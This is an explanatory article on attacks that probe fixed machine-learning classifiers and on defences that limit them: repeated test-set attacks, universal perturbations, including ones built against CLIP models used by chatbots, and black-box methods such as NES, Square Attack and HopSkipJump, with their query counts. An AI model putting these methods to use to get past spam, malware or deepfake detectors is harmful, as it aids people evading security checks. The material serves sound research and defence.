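# Repeated and correlated query attacks on a fixed classifier, and the defences that limit them

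## What it means to probe a fixed classifier

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, an email or a computer file, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam", or the name of the animal in a picture. Engineers now build most classifiers with machine learning. They run a training algorithm on many labelled examples, and it adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the program labels most of the examples correctly. The engineers then freeze the parameters and put the program into service. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, gives a practical reason for freezing them: a team can test a finished model rigorously before release, but further training sometimes ruins a model, and nobody could verify in advance that a stream of updates would stay reliable.

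A deployed classifier is usually fixed, meaning its rule for turning inputs into labels does not change between queries (individual inputs sent to it). This consistency helps both honest users and attackers. An attacker who can send inputs and see the results can use each result to choose a better input until the classifier makes an error, then reuse that error. This matters wherever someone gains from a wrong label, as spammers, malware authors and people with forged photographs do.

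### Threes and sevens

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained about the simplest image classifier there is, one that tells handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s. Each image has 784 pixels, and each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies every pixel x by a weight w of its own, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

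score = w·x + b

Suppose a positive score gives the label "7" and a negative score gives "3". The images that score exactly zero form the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs labelled "7" from inputs labelled "3". In a large neural network, the boundary bends in complicated ways but still separates inputs with different labels. This classifier mislabelled 1.6% of ordinary test images.

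An attacker can push the score for an image of a 3 towards "7" by raising every pixel with a positive weight by a small amount ε and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by ε. All 784 changes push the score in the same direction, so it grows by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the average absolute value is m and ε is 0.25, the score grows by 0.25 × 784 × m, or 196m, whereas changing one typical pixel would move it by only 0.25m. With ε at 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read the digits because the pixels in these images are close to being either ink or no ink.

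The altered image is an adversarial example, the alteration is a perturbation, and ε is the size limit. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) gives the usual formal definition. If a model f labels an input x correctly, then x′ = x + δ is an adversarial example when f(x′) differs from the true label and ‖δ‖ < ε, where ‖δ‖ is an agreed measure of the perturbation's size. For the digits, the measure is the largest change to any single pixel. ε can be very small. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007 to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large image network, gave to a photograph. That value corresponds to the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, which stores each pixel in 8 bits and so discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range.

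According to Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, researchers limit the size of a perturbation so that they can test a classifier on inputs that no person has labelled. If the change is small enough, they can assume that the true label has stayed the same. Real attackers don't have to respect this limit. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an undetectable change and found no compelling case. Someone who streams a pirated boxing match, for example, can visibly crop the picture because the viewers want the pirate to succeed. The same group also tested a digit classifier that had withstood many attempts to break it with small perturbations. They drew a line across each image at a random angle, and the classifier made an error after a median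 of six queries.

### What the attacker can see

The attack on the 3s and 7s required white-box access, meaning access to the classifier's parameters. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) regards black-box attacks as the most practical, because they go through the interface that every normal user has. Authors use the term "black-box" inconsistently, as Goodfellow complained in 2018, and exactly what a query returns makes a great difference.

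Suppose the digit classifier is a public service that returns a probability along with the label. An attacker who cannot see the weights sends an image of a 3, brightens one pixel, sends it again and checks whether the probability of "7" went up or down, which shows whether that pixel's weight is positive or negative. If the service reports enough decimal places, the attacker can find the sign of every weight with 785 queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel. The white-box attack used only these signs. Attacks that use such confidence scores are called score-based.

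If the service returns only the label, the same procedure reveals almost nothing, because brightening one pixel of a clear 3 leaves the label at "3". A single pixel can change the label only when the image is already very near the decision boundary. Decision-based attacks, which use only labels, therefore have to find the boundary and move along it. Hiding the scores makes an attack harder but not impossible. NIST reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

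### The assumption that attackers break

When researchers report that a classifier has a 2% error rate, they assume that its inputs are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. "Identically distributed" means that the inputs in use come from the same source as the training and test examples, with the same mixture of easy and hard cases. "Independent" means that no input depends on the ones before it. If both conditions hold, a classifier with a 2% error rate in testing should have an error rate of about 2% in use.

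An attacker can violate the first condition by sending unusual inputs, such as the perturbed digits or a stop sign with carefully placed stickers. Making such inputs doesn't require computation. When Goodfellow photographed an apple inside a mesh bag, a leading vision model returned only the tag "material".

An attacker can violate independence using only ordinary pictures. The attacker sends them until the classifier gets one wrong, then sends only that one, a procedure that Gilmer and colleagues discuss as the test set attack. Every picture in the sequence might have come from the laboratory's own test collection. Only the order is suspicious, because the attacker chose each later picture based on an earlier result.

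Most research on defences has dealt with unusual inputs. In the standard measurement, researchers draw starting images at random, find the worst perturbation they can for each one, and report the average error. Only the perturbation is adversarial, though a real attacker may well be free to choose the starting image too. Goodfellow concludes that a defence can do well on this measure and still give no protection against someone who needs just one error. In their main text, Gilmer and colleagues treat a higher error rate on ordinary inputs as a loss of security and advise designers to lower it. Goodfellow, a co-author, dissents in the same paper, arguing that for security the number of errors matters less than whether they are easy to find, common to many models and repeatable. He seems right about a fixed classifier under patient attack, because a lower error rate makes the first error take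 longer to find but does not stop the attacker from reusing it.

### Repeating and searching

Goodfellow uses "correlated attacks" for anything that breaks independence. Amich and colleagues usefully distinguish two activities. A repeated attack reuses an input or a perturbation that has already fooled the classifier. A correlated query attack is a sequence of queries in which the attacker chooses each one using the answers to earlier ones. Querying the digit classifier pixel by pixel is a crude correlated query attack, because the attacker can learn how to build the final image only by comparing answers. Sending that final image again the next day is a repeated attack.

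An attacker often searches for an input that gets past the classifier and then sends it repeatedly. Vague or unreliable answers hinder the search, but repetition needs no answers as long as the classifier has not changed. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) measures repetition against malware detectors by sending a successful adversarial example 100 times and counting how often it gets through. The rate for static single models was 100%, as expected, because a fixed rule with no randomness gives the same result for the same input.

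An attacker can sometimes reuse a perturbation on different inputs. In the example of the 3s and 7s, the pattern of raised and lowered pixels depends on the weights, not on the image, so an attacker who has worked it out for one 3 can add it to other 3s.

### The guarded door and the anonymous upload

Whether anyone can carry out such a search depends largely on what surrounds the classifier. Goodfellow contrasts two cases. In one, a guard at the entrance to a secure building photographs each visitor, and a face recognition system checks the photograph against a list of people with permission to enter. The attacker wears glasses with a printed pattern designed to make the system mistake the wearer for somebody on the list. If the only way to test a pair of glasses is to walk up to the door, each failure may end in arrest, and a person who keeps coming back in different glasses is more conspicuous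 every time. Here a low error rate on perturbed faces has real value as a deterrent. (The guard helps in another way: Gilmer and colleagues point out that the guard might compare the visitor with the matching picture, in which case a good prosthetic disguise would serve the attacker better than the glasses.)

Face recognition looks much less secure without a guard present. NIST reports that ID.me, an online identity check used by American state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or presented deepfakes and pictures of others to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. We can't tell from the count how many of them adjusted their next attempt based on the last, but it suggests how readily people try when failure has few consequences.

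Goodfellow's other case is a detector of synthetic images that is correct 99% of the time on a test collection. A propagandist opens several anonymous accounts, uploads candidate fakes one after another and watches which ones the detector flags. The propagandist faces no penalty for a flagged image and needs only one to pass. It doesn't much matter which one, since many different images could damage the same political cause. That image then circulates having passed the detector, which makes it more credible than if there had been no detector. Goodfellow offered this as a hypothetical for the short run, and expected that with enough data and computing power forgers would eventually make such detectors no better than guessing.

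Legislators have since asked for something similar. AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an archived copy of the statute as first passed, required large providers of generative AI to offer the public a free detection tool that accepted uploads and automated calls. It also barred them from collecting personal information about the tool's users, with a narrow exception for feedback. Providers could place only reasonable limits on access, and only in response to demonstrable security risks. That wording is no longer the law, because an amendment of 30 September 2026 rewrote the detection duties weeks after the act took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) describes a European code that calls for providers to open detection mechanisms to users, researchers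 and the media, among others. The parallel with Goodfellow's detector is loose, because the Californian tool had to recognise only the provider's own output and could do so by reading a hidden mark in the file. Still, a person trying to strip the mark could have used the tool to check each attempt, and the provider could not have kept a record of who was using it.

### Probing offline

The guard at the door is no help if the attackers can practise elsewhere. Goodfellow notes that when the face recognition system is a commercial product, they can buy a copy, test glasses against it in private for as long as they like, and come to the building once, with a pair that works. The error rate is then roughly the share of the population whose faces some pair of glasses could get past the system, rather than the chance that a given attempt at the door succeeds. A low rate still means the attackers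 must recruit someone with both a suitable face and the skills for the job, which Goodfellow considers a mitigating factor, not a full defence.

Attackers who cannot buy the model may be able to obtain it another way or imitate it. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed et al., 2024) describes some real incidents. A misconfigured server at Clearview AI, a face recognition company, exposed source code and credentials with which an intruder could have downloaded the model itself. Proofpoint, an email security company, included its model's outputs in the headers of the emails it scanned, so researchers sent it many emails, trained a substitute model on the results and used the substitute to design messages that evaded the original. Kaspersky's researchers did much the same to their own company's malware detector, which would label anything a user submitted. A substitute is less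 reliable than a bought copy because an input that fools it may not fool the target, but the substitute improves as the attacker collects more of the target's outputs.

Eykholt and colleagues use these incidents to criticize their own field. Researchers usually grant the attacker unlimited queries and then demand a model that withstands them, whereas a login page locks the account after a few wrong passwords, and nobody expects the password to withstand unlimited guesses. The criticism is fair for online probing, which the operator can observe, but it doesn't apply to an attacker with a private copy of the classifier, whose queries never reach the operator.

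There are four kinds of defence against probing, and an operator can combine them. Limiting each user's queries, or charging for them, makes a long search impossible or more expensive than the error is worth to the attacker. Stateful detection compares each new query with stored earlier ones and treats a close resemblance as a sign of attack. Adding randomness to the answers makes it hard to tell whether a change in the output came from the change in the input or from chance. Replacing the deployed models after a set number of queries, a form of moving target defence, limits how long the attacker's findings stay useful.

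## Repeating an input or perturbation that has worked

In the test set attack, the attacker sends ordinary pictures until the classifier mislabels one, then resends that picture. This takes no skill in machine learning. Goodfellow described the attack in his 2018 lecture and, in his 2019 research agenda, worked out how much damage it can do. People already look for such errors for fun. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for photographs that had fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. They found examples including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

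The damage depends on r, the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier mislabels, and m, the number of queries the attacker can make. Goodfellow takes a classifier with r = 0.02 and sets m at 10,000, the number of test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. If honest users sent 10,000 such photographs, about 200 of the answers would be wrong. An attacker needs 1/r, or 50, tries on average to find the first error and can then repeat that input for the other 9,950 queries. Including the first error, 9,951 of the 10,000 answers are wrong, or 99.51%.

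Goodfellow's general formula subtracts the average search time from m:

error rate under attack ≈ (m − 1/r)/m = 1 − 1/(rm)

For any r above zero, this rate approaches 100% as m grows. Goodfellow also estimated that holding it to 5% over 10,000 queries would require an r of roughly 0.0001, or one error in 10,000 ordinary pictures.

### The exact count

That answer is too lenient by a factor of ten. The formula assumes every attacker finds an error after exactly 1/r queries, but the number varies by chance. When 1/r is close to m, many attackers run out of queries before they find an error, while others find one early and have thousands of queries left.

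The exact figure is not hard to derive. Query t produces an error if the attacker has found a mislabelled picture by then, whether on query t itself or earlier. The chance that t ordinary pictures in a row all get correct labels is (1 − r)^t, so the chance of an error on query t is 1 − (1 − r)^t. Adding this up for t = 1 to m, with the usual formula for a geometric series, gives

expected errors = m − (1 − r)(1 − (1 − r)^m)/r

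With r = 0.02 and m = 10,000, the term (1 − r)^m is practically zero and the result is 10,000 − 49 = 9,951, the same as in Goodfellow's example. The two formulas part company when rm comes down to about 1. For 10,000 queries:

| Ordinary error rate r | Chance of finding any error | Approximate error rate under attack | Exact expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | nearly 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
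| 0.001 | nearly 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 9.5% | −900% | 4.8% |

At r = 0.0001, the approximation implies almost complete safety, but the true expected rate is 37%. Keeping that rate to 5% requires an r near 0.00001. When rm is well below 1, the expected rate is about rm/2, so the tolerable r is inversely proportional to m. For a million queries, the 5% limit allows about one error in ten million pictures.

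The average is also a slightly misleading target. At r = 0.00001, nine attackers in ten find no errors, and the tenth gets about half of the 10,000 queries through. An operator who can't tolerate even one successful attacker should look at the chance of a first error. When rm is small, this chance is roughly rm, or about twice the expected rate.

Goodfellow doubted that classifiers could reach an error rate as low as 0.0001 on many tasks. Some inputs are so ambiguous that even the best possible classifier would make mistakes, and he thought this minimum error rate, called the Bayes error rate, was often well above 0.0001. Assuming such a low rate therefore makes his conclusion stronger. Letting the classifier decline to answer when it is unsure lowers r, since it will decline on many inputs that it would have mislabelled, but the argument still holds because the same formula applies to the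 remaining errors.

### Robust models and particular targets

Most work on defences has gone into two methods that deal with perturbations. In adversarial training, developers perturb the training examples to be as misleading as possible and train the model to label them correctly anyway. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no perturbation below a set size can change the label of a given input. Both can make a model much harder to fool with small changes, but neither stops replay, because the finished model still applies a fixed rule and mislabels some ordinary inputs. It often mislabels more of them than an undefended model would, which shortens the attacker's search. Gilmer and colleagues list eleven papers whose defences raised the error rate on the ordinary test set.

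A certificate may even help the attacker a little. It proves that the label will stay the same, but not that the label is correct. If a certified model confidently mislabels a photograph, the attacker may be able to add slightly different noise to each copy, perhaps to get past a defence that stores earlier queries, and be sure of getting the same wrong label each time. The proof also covers only one measure of perturbation size, as Goodfellow pointed out in his 2018 lecture, so it does not apply if the attacker makes a different kind of change.

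The attack is less effective when it is targeted, meaning that the attacker needs one particular wrong label. In that case, r is the rate at which the classifier gives that label by mistake. Goodfellow suggests dividing the ordinary r by the number of classes as a rough estimate. For the CIFAR-10 classifier this gives 0.002, so the search takes 500 queries on average and the error rate over 10,000 queries is still 95%. With 1,000 classes and the same 2% of errors, r falls to 0.00002, fewer than one attacker in five finds a suitable error, and the expected error rate is about 9%. In speech recognition, where every possible sentence counts as a class, the attack hardly works.

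Dividing evenly is crude, because classifiers confuse some classes far more often than others, and someone who wants a cat labelled as a dog will wait less than someone who wants it labelled as a truck. It also offers little reassurance to operators of spam filters and malware detectors, which have only two classes, because the attacker needs only one kind of mistake, letting a bad item through. The risk there depends on the share of spam or malware that the filter misses, and on whether the item that gets through is useful to the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues borrow a distinction from older work on spam between a spammer who will settle for any message that passes and one who must deliver a particular message. The first can use the test set attack unchanged, while the second has to alter the message until it passes but can then resend it just as freely.

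### Is it worth reducing errors?

The exact formula shows that the disagreement between Gilmer's group and Goodfellow over lowering the ordinary error rate depends largely on how many queries the attacker gets. Suppose a designer halves r from 0.02 to 0.01. Over 10,000 queries, the error rate under attack drops only from 99.5% to 99.0%. Over ten queries, it drops by roughly half, from 10.4% to 5.3%.

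Gilmer and colleagues considered attackers who can make only a few queries. In one of their cases, a social network might ban a user after the first pornographic upload. They also argue that, in general, a classifier that errs over a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow's dissent in the same paper gives a counterexample, the attack used on the 3s and 7s. This attack produces one exact point from each picture. Together these points have no volume, yet an attacker can find them directly, and for most undefended models they are very likely to be errors.

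Gilmer and colleagues also cite an experiment on an artificial dataset where the error rate on ordinary examples was below one in 100 million. Someone sending ordinary examples would need more than 100 million tries on average to find an error, but an adversary who could search by altering the inputs still found errors reliably. They take this as a reason to reduce errors further, because the networks on that dataset were already about as robust as their error rate allowed. They acknowledge that nobody has shown such a tight link between error rate and robustness for real images. I.i.d. testing would not have warned the operator about this adversary, because r determines the expected wait only for an attacker who sends ordinary examples without searching.

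Goodfellow advises weighting each kind of error by how often it will occur in use. In one comparison from his 2018 lecture, a model trained to resist perturbations was a better choice than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of its inputs would be adversarial. He noted that this calculation assumes that every model is attacked equally often, whereas a weaker model may attract more attacks. By 2019 he had called any fixed model a "sitting duck", including one that gives random answers with fixed probabilities. He wanted models that keep changing after deployment.

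No achievable r protects a fixed classifier against unlimited queries, but lowering r proportionally increases the time an attacker needs. This helps an operator who can cut the attacker off or replace the model before the attack succeeds. So the advice to reduce errors makes most sense when combined with a limit on m, which the advice doesn't include.

### One perturbation for many inputs

Resending a single picture is useful only if that picture is what the attacker wants to get through. Someone with a thousand different pictures would prefer an alteration that works on all of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such alterations exist for large image networks. They defined a universal perturbation as a single pattern v, no larger than a set size ξ, that changes the label of at least a chosen share of all natural images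 when added to them:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here f(x) is the label that the classifier gives to image x, and δ is the share of images on which the pattern may fail. The group built v up gradually, starting from zero:

1. Take the next image from a training collection and add the current v. If the label already changes, move on.
2. If it does not, calculate the smallest extra change that would carry the image across the decision boundary, and add that to v.
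3. If v now exceeds the size limit, shrink it back to the limit.
4. Go through the collection repeatedly until v changes the label of the desired share of images.

They ran this on 10,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and limited v to changing each pixel by at most 10 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Then they added the finished pattern to 50,000 images not used to make it. The fooling ratio (the share of images whose label changed) ranged from 77.8% to 93.7% across six networks. Even a pattern made from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed the labels of more than 30% of new images on one network.

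The classifier of 3s and 7s helps explain why this works. Its decision boundary is flat, so the shortest way across it runs in the same direction from every 3. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest way across a deep network's boundary from many photographs. The directions differed, but most lay close to a space with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. When they compared patterns of the same overall size, a random one changed 10% of labels, a random one from that smaller space changed 38%, and the constructed universal pattern changed 85%. An attacker can therefore learn a good deal about the boundary near other photographs from the boundary near one.

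The group also tried to remove the weakness by retraining one network on images carrying ten different universal perturbations, then computed a new perturbation against the retrained network. The fooling ratio fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, but rose to 80.0% after a second round. These figures are for new perturbations and do not show whether the old ones still worked, which is what matters to an attacker with a stored pattern.

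Later methods are stronger. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares them with the original method on five older networks, with the same limit of 10 brightness steps. The original method averaged 82.5% and the paper's own method 95.9%. At each step, the new method first adjusts the network and the images slightly to make the network more confident in its labels, and then improves the pattern. The pattern is therefore trained against a network that is harder to fool than the real one. With only 500 images to work from, the new method improved on the best earlier one by about 12% on average.

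These attackers could see inside the network, but other methods need less information. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) covers methods that need no training images. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, use an evolutionary search, which keeps and recombines the best-performing patterns and so doesn't need to calculate how the output responds to each pixel. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the idea from images to network intrusion detectors, where computing a separate perturbation for each sample would be a burden in a large attack.

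CLIP is a family of models that turn images and texts into lists of numbers that a program can compare. Many chatbots that accept pictures use these models to process them. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) made a single pattern, which changes pixels by at most 12 brightness steps, that disrupts many CLIP models across different datasets and tasks, including captioning pictures and answering questions about them. They collected up to 64 publicly available models of this family and, at each step, trained the pattern mostly against the few it was fooling least. Making the pattern requires no queries to the target, and an attacker only has to add it to each image. The resulting queries look like unrelated photographs to the operator, so a defence that checks only for exact duplicates would miss them.

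A universal pattern gives the attacker less control over the classifier's output than a perturbation made for one image. In the original experiments, the classifier assigned most images one of a few "dominant" labels that the attacker had not chosen. Huang and colleagues also make targeted versions, which push images towards a text description the attacker chooses.

### Choosing the easiest inputs

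An attacker can also use fewer queries by choosing which images to alter. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of black-box attacks, found that the number of queries needed varies greatly between images and depends mainly on where the original image lies in relation to the model's errors. The average query counts that researchers usually report therefore apply to an attacker who does not choose among images.

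*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) measured how many queries an attacker saves by attacking only the easiest images. Against an ImageNet classifier, the easiest tenth of the images took 1,522 queries each on average, compared with 14,828 for all of them. It is hard to know in advance which images are easy, so the attacker uses local models trained for the same task and proceeds in two phases. In the first, the attacker perturbs every image until it fools the local models, ranks the images by how little work this took, and sends each perturbed image to the target once, easiest first. Some fool the target immediately. In the second, the attacker uses the returned confidence scores to find which of the remaining images came closest to fooling the target, and starts a full query-by-query search on those.

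They tried this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, with 1,000 images to choose from. Getting ten adversarial examples took 20.4 queries on average. An attacker who took the images in random order, and searched on each until the search succeeded or reached a limit, needed 24,054 queries.

Most of that gap comes from trying every perturbed image once before spending more queries on any of them. Doing this in random order reduced the queries needed for ten successes from 24,054 to 100.8, and the ranking reduced them further to 20. On ImageNet the ranking did even less for the first success. The two-phase attack needed 28 queries instead of 15,046, but about three of the 100 perturbed images fooled the target at once, so an attacker trying them in random order would expect to find one after about 25. When the attacker had no local models and ranked the unaltered ImageNet photographs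 by the target's scores, the first success took 32,490 queries, more than the 22,178 for random order, though by the tenth success the ranking was well ahead. Suya and colleagues suspect that the target's scores on natural photographs are a poor guide because ImageNet models fit such photographs too closely.

The test set attack is also faster when the attacker starts with adversarial examples made on other models instead of ordinary pictures. Goodfellow had noted that this could raise r. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, about 10% of the images perturbed on ordinary local models fooled the adversarially trained target, compared with about 41% of those perturbed on adversarially trained local models. With the ranking, the first success took 1.4 queries on average using the ordinary local models, and came on the first query in all five runs using the adversarially trained ones. An attacker who would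 accept any error could then repeat the successful input for as long as the model stayed in place.

Not every attacker can choose among inputs. A propagandist with many damaging fakes can discard the ones that fail to evade the classifier and upload the rest, but an intruder trying to pass a face recognition check has only one face to start from.

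## Learning from a sequence of dependent queries

An attacker who starts with only one input, like the intruder with one face, has to alter it until the classifier accepts it, and can use each answer to decide what to try next.

In the simplest case, an attacker blends an image of a handwritten 3 with an image of a 7, taking a share t of every pixel from the 7 and the rest from the 3. The digit classifier labels the blend "3" at t = 0 and "7" at t = 1. Its score changes steadily in between, so the label changes exactly once. The attacker wants the blend closest to the 3 that still gets the label "7", so they have to find the value of t where the label changes.

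With bisection, the attacker first tries t = 0.5. If the answer is "3", the change lies between 0.5 and 1, and the next query is 0.75. If the answer is "7", the next query is 0.25. Each answer halves the interval that contains the change, so ten queries narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original width.

If the attacker instead picks values of t at random, then after n queries the nearest value below the change and the nearest value above it are each about 1/n away on average, which leaves an interval about 2/n wide. Narrowing it to 1/1,024 takes about 2,000 queries. Evenly spaced values chosen in advance would still take 1,023.

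Random queries do badly because most of them land where the attacker already knows the answer. After 100 of them, the remaining interval is about 0.02 wide, so roughly 98 of the next 100 will fall outside it. A bisection query always goes where the two answers are equally likely, as far as the attacker can tell. The gap between the methods widens as the required precision increases. Reaching a precision of one part in a million takes 20 bisection queries or about two million random ones. Bisection's weakness is that every query relies on all the earlier answers, so one false answer sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. Replacing the classifier partway through can do the same.

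Attackers use bisection constantly, but only as one part of a larger search, because the line between two pictures is one of many directions in which a picture can be changed. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, three for each pixel, and any combination of them can be altered. The boundary is usually much nearer in some direction that looks like noise than in the direction of another photograph. Attackers therefore put most of their effort into finding a good direction, and their method depends on what the service returns.

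### Estimating slopes from scores

When the service returns scores, the attacker can measure how steeply a score rises or falls with each brightness value. Together, these slopes form the gradient, which shows which way to change every value at once. Measuring the slopes one at a time worked for the 784 pixels of the digit classifier. But Inception v3, a large image network, takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 values in total. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that raising and lowering each value in turn would take 536,406 queries. In a deep network the slopes also change as the picture changes, so the attacker would have to measure them again after every step.

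It is much cheaper to disturb all the values together. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, do this with a method called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). The attacker draws a random pattern v that assigns +1 or −1 to every value, then sends two pictures, one with the pattern added at a small strength δ and one with it subtracted. The difference between the two scores, divided by 2δ, is the slope along that pattern. The attacker multiplies this slope by the pattern and averages the results over n patterns:

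g ≈ (1/n) Σ vᵢ · [f(x + δvᵢ) − f(x − δvᵢ)] / 2δ

Here f is the quantity that the attacker wants to change. Uesato's group used the lead of the correct label over its strongest rival.

The classifier of 3s and 7s shows why the average works. Its score is w·x + b, so the fraction in the formula is exactly w·v, the sum of the weights, each with a random sign. Multiplying by the pattern's entry for pixel j always gives that pixel's weight a plus sign, because (−1) × (−1) and 1 × 1 are both 1. Every other weight keeps a random sign. When the results are averaged over many patterns, the other weights cancel and the weight of pixel j remains. Each pair of queries therefore gives a little information about every pixel rather than complete information about one.

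Ilyas and colleagues use natural evolution strategies (NES), which amounts to the same calculation with bell-curve noise in place of the +1s and −1s. For each estimate, they send 50 noisy copies of the current picture, in 25 mirrored pairs. They then move every value a small fixed step in the estimated direction, trim any change that exceeds the size limit, and repeat from the new picture.

An estimate from 25 patterns is very poor. Its cosine with the true gradient (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) should be about √(25/268,203), or 0.01. Even this slight alignment is enough if the attacker repeats the estimate many times. The group attacked Inception v3 with 1,000 photographs, allowing changes of up to 0.05 of the brightness range and choosing the wrong target label at random. They succeeded with 99.2% of the photographs, using a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 estimates.

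They also attacked Google's commercial image-labelling service, which returned only a short list of labels with scores. The list for a photograph of skiers did not include "dog", so they had no "dog" score to raise and started from a photograph of a dog instead. They moved the picture as close to the skiers as they could while keeping "dog" on the list, used NES to raise the "dog" score again, and repeated these two steps. The final picture looked like the skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%.

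Finite differences also defeat some defences that stop white-box attacks. A designer can make a network's exact gradient useless by adding steps that are flat or jagged at a very small scale. SPSA can still estimate the overall slope because it compares two points a measurable distance apart. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that cleans up each picture before classifying it. Its accuracy on perturbed ImageNet pictures was 75% in the original evaluation, but SPSA reduced it to 0%. They also tried NES and thought the choice between such methods relatively unimportant.

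### Trying changes at random

An attacker who can see the classifier's scores can also attack it without estimating gradients. In *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), the attacker changes one square patch of the picture, checks the new scores, and keeps the change only if the correct label's lead has shrunk.

The attack starts by covering the photograph with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by the full amount allowed. Each later query overwrites the perturbation in one randomly placed square, again with the largest change allowed. The first squares cover 5% of the image, about 50 by 50 pixels in a photograph of the usual size, and they get smaller on a fixed schedule. The attacker learns from each answer only whether that square helped, and builds the next query on the better version.

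Square Attack, though simple, outperformed the gradient estimators of its day. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, it found an error for practically all of 1,000 photographs, with an average of 73 queries and a median of 11. Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients, averaged 727. On VGG-16, another network, Square Attack's median was a single query, so the stripes alone were usually enough to cause an error. These attacks accepted any wrong label, which is much easier than reaching a chosen one, as NES had to, so the median of 11 queries is not comparable with the 11,550 for NES.

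Much of the gain comes from changing the pixels in a square. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changed pixels at random, the average number of queries rose from 73 to 339. These networks begin by passing small square filters over the picture. A solid square of one colour fully covers more filter positions than any other shape of the same area, so it disturbs the filters' outputs more. This holds for the whole family of models, so the attacker benefits without having seen the network.

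### Using only the label

Small changes to a picture rarely alter its label, so Ilyas and colleagues scored each picture by sending 50 slightly noisy copies and measuring the share that got the label they wanted. Estimating one gradient requires scores for 50 pictures, or 2,500 queries, and the median attack took 2.7 million queries.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, found a better approach, the Boundary Attack. It starts from a picture that already has a wrong label, however different it looks from the original, and gradually reduces the difference. The attacker takes a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original, and asks for the label. If it is still wrong, the attacker takes a small step towards the original and asks again. If either step loses the wrong label, the attacker undoes it and tries another.

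The attacker also uses the answers to set the step length. A smooth boundary looks flat close up, so about half of the random sideways steps should stay on the wrong side of it. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local curvature and the attacker shortens them. In one example, Brendel's group began with a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person could see only the cat, but the network still labelled the picture "Dalmatian".

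To run until it could make no more progress, the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per picture on ResNet-50. Part of the trouble is that the attacker throws away every step that fails, although a failure also shows something about where the boundary is. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, make use of the failures. Each round of their attack has three parts:

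1. Bisect between the original and the current mislabelled picture to find a point x on the boundary.
2. Send B pictures x + δu, each with its own random direction u and all at the same small distance δ from x. Average the directions, counting those that got a wrong label as they are and those that got the correct label with their signs reversed.
3. Move from x in the averaged direction, starting with a long step and halving it until the label is wrong. Then return to the first part.

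The calculation in the second part is

direction ≈ (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu) · u

where φ is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the correct one. It works for the same reason as SPSA, except that each answer gives only the sign of a difference and not its size. The attacker has to be on the boundary for this, because anywhere else all B answers would probably be the same and the average would be pure noise. That is why each round begins with a bisection.

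Other label-only attacks divide their queries differently between bisection and single checks. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) describes how most of them choose a direction, find the distance to the boundary along it, and adjust the direction to shorten that distance. An attack called OPT measures the exact distance along many random variations of the current direction, using a bisection for each. Its successor, Sign-OPT, sends one query per variation and learns only whether the boundary is nearer, which turned out to be more useful than measuring the exact distance in fewer directions. By the paper's count, measuring distances took 98% of OPT's queries, 23% of Sign-OPT's and 7% of HopSkipJump's.

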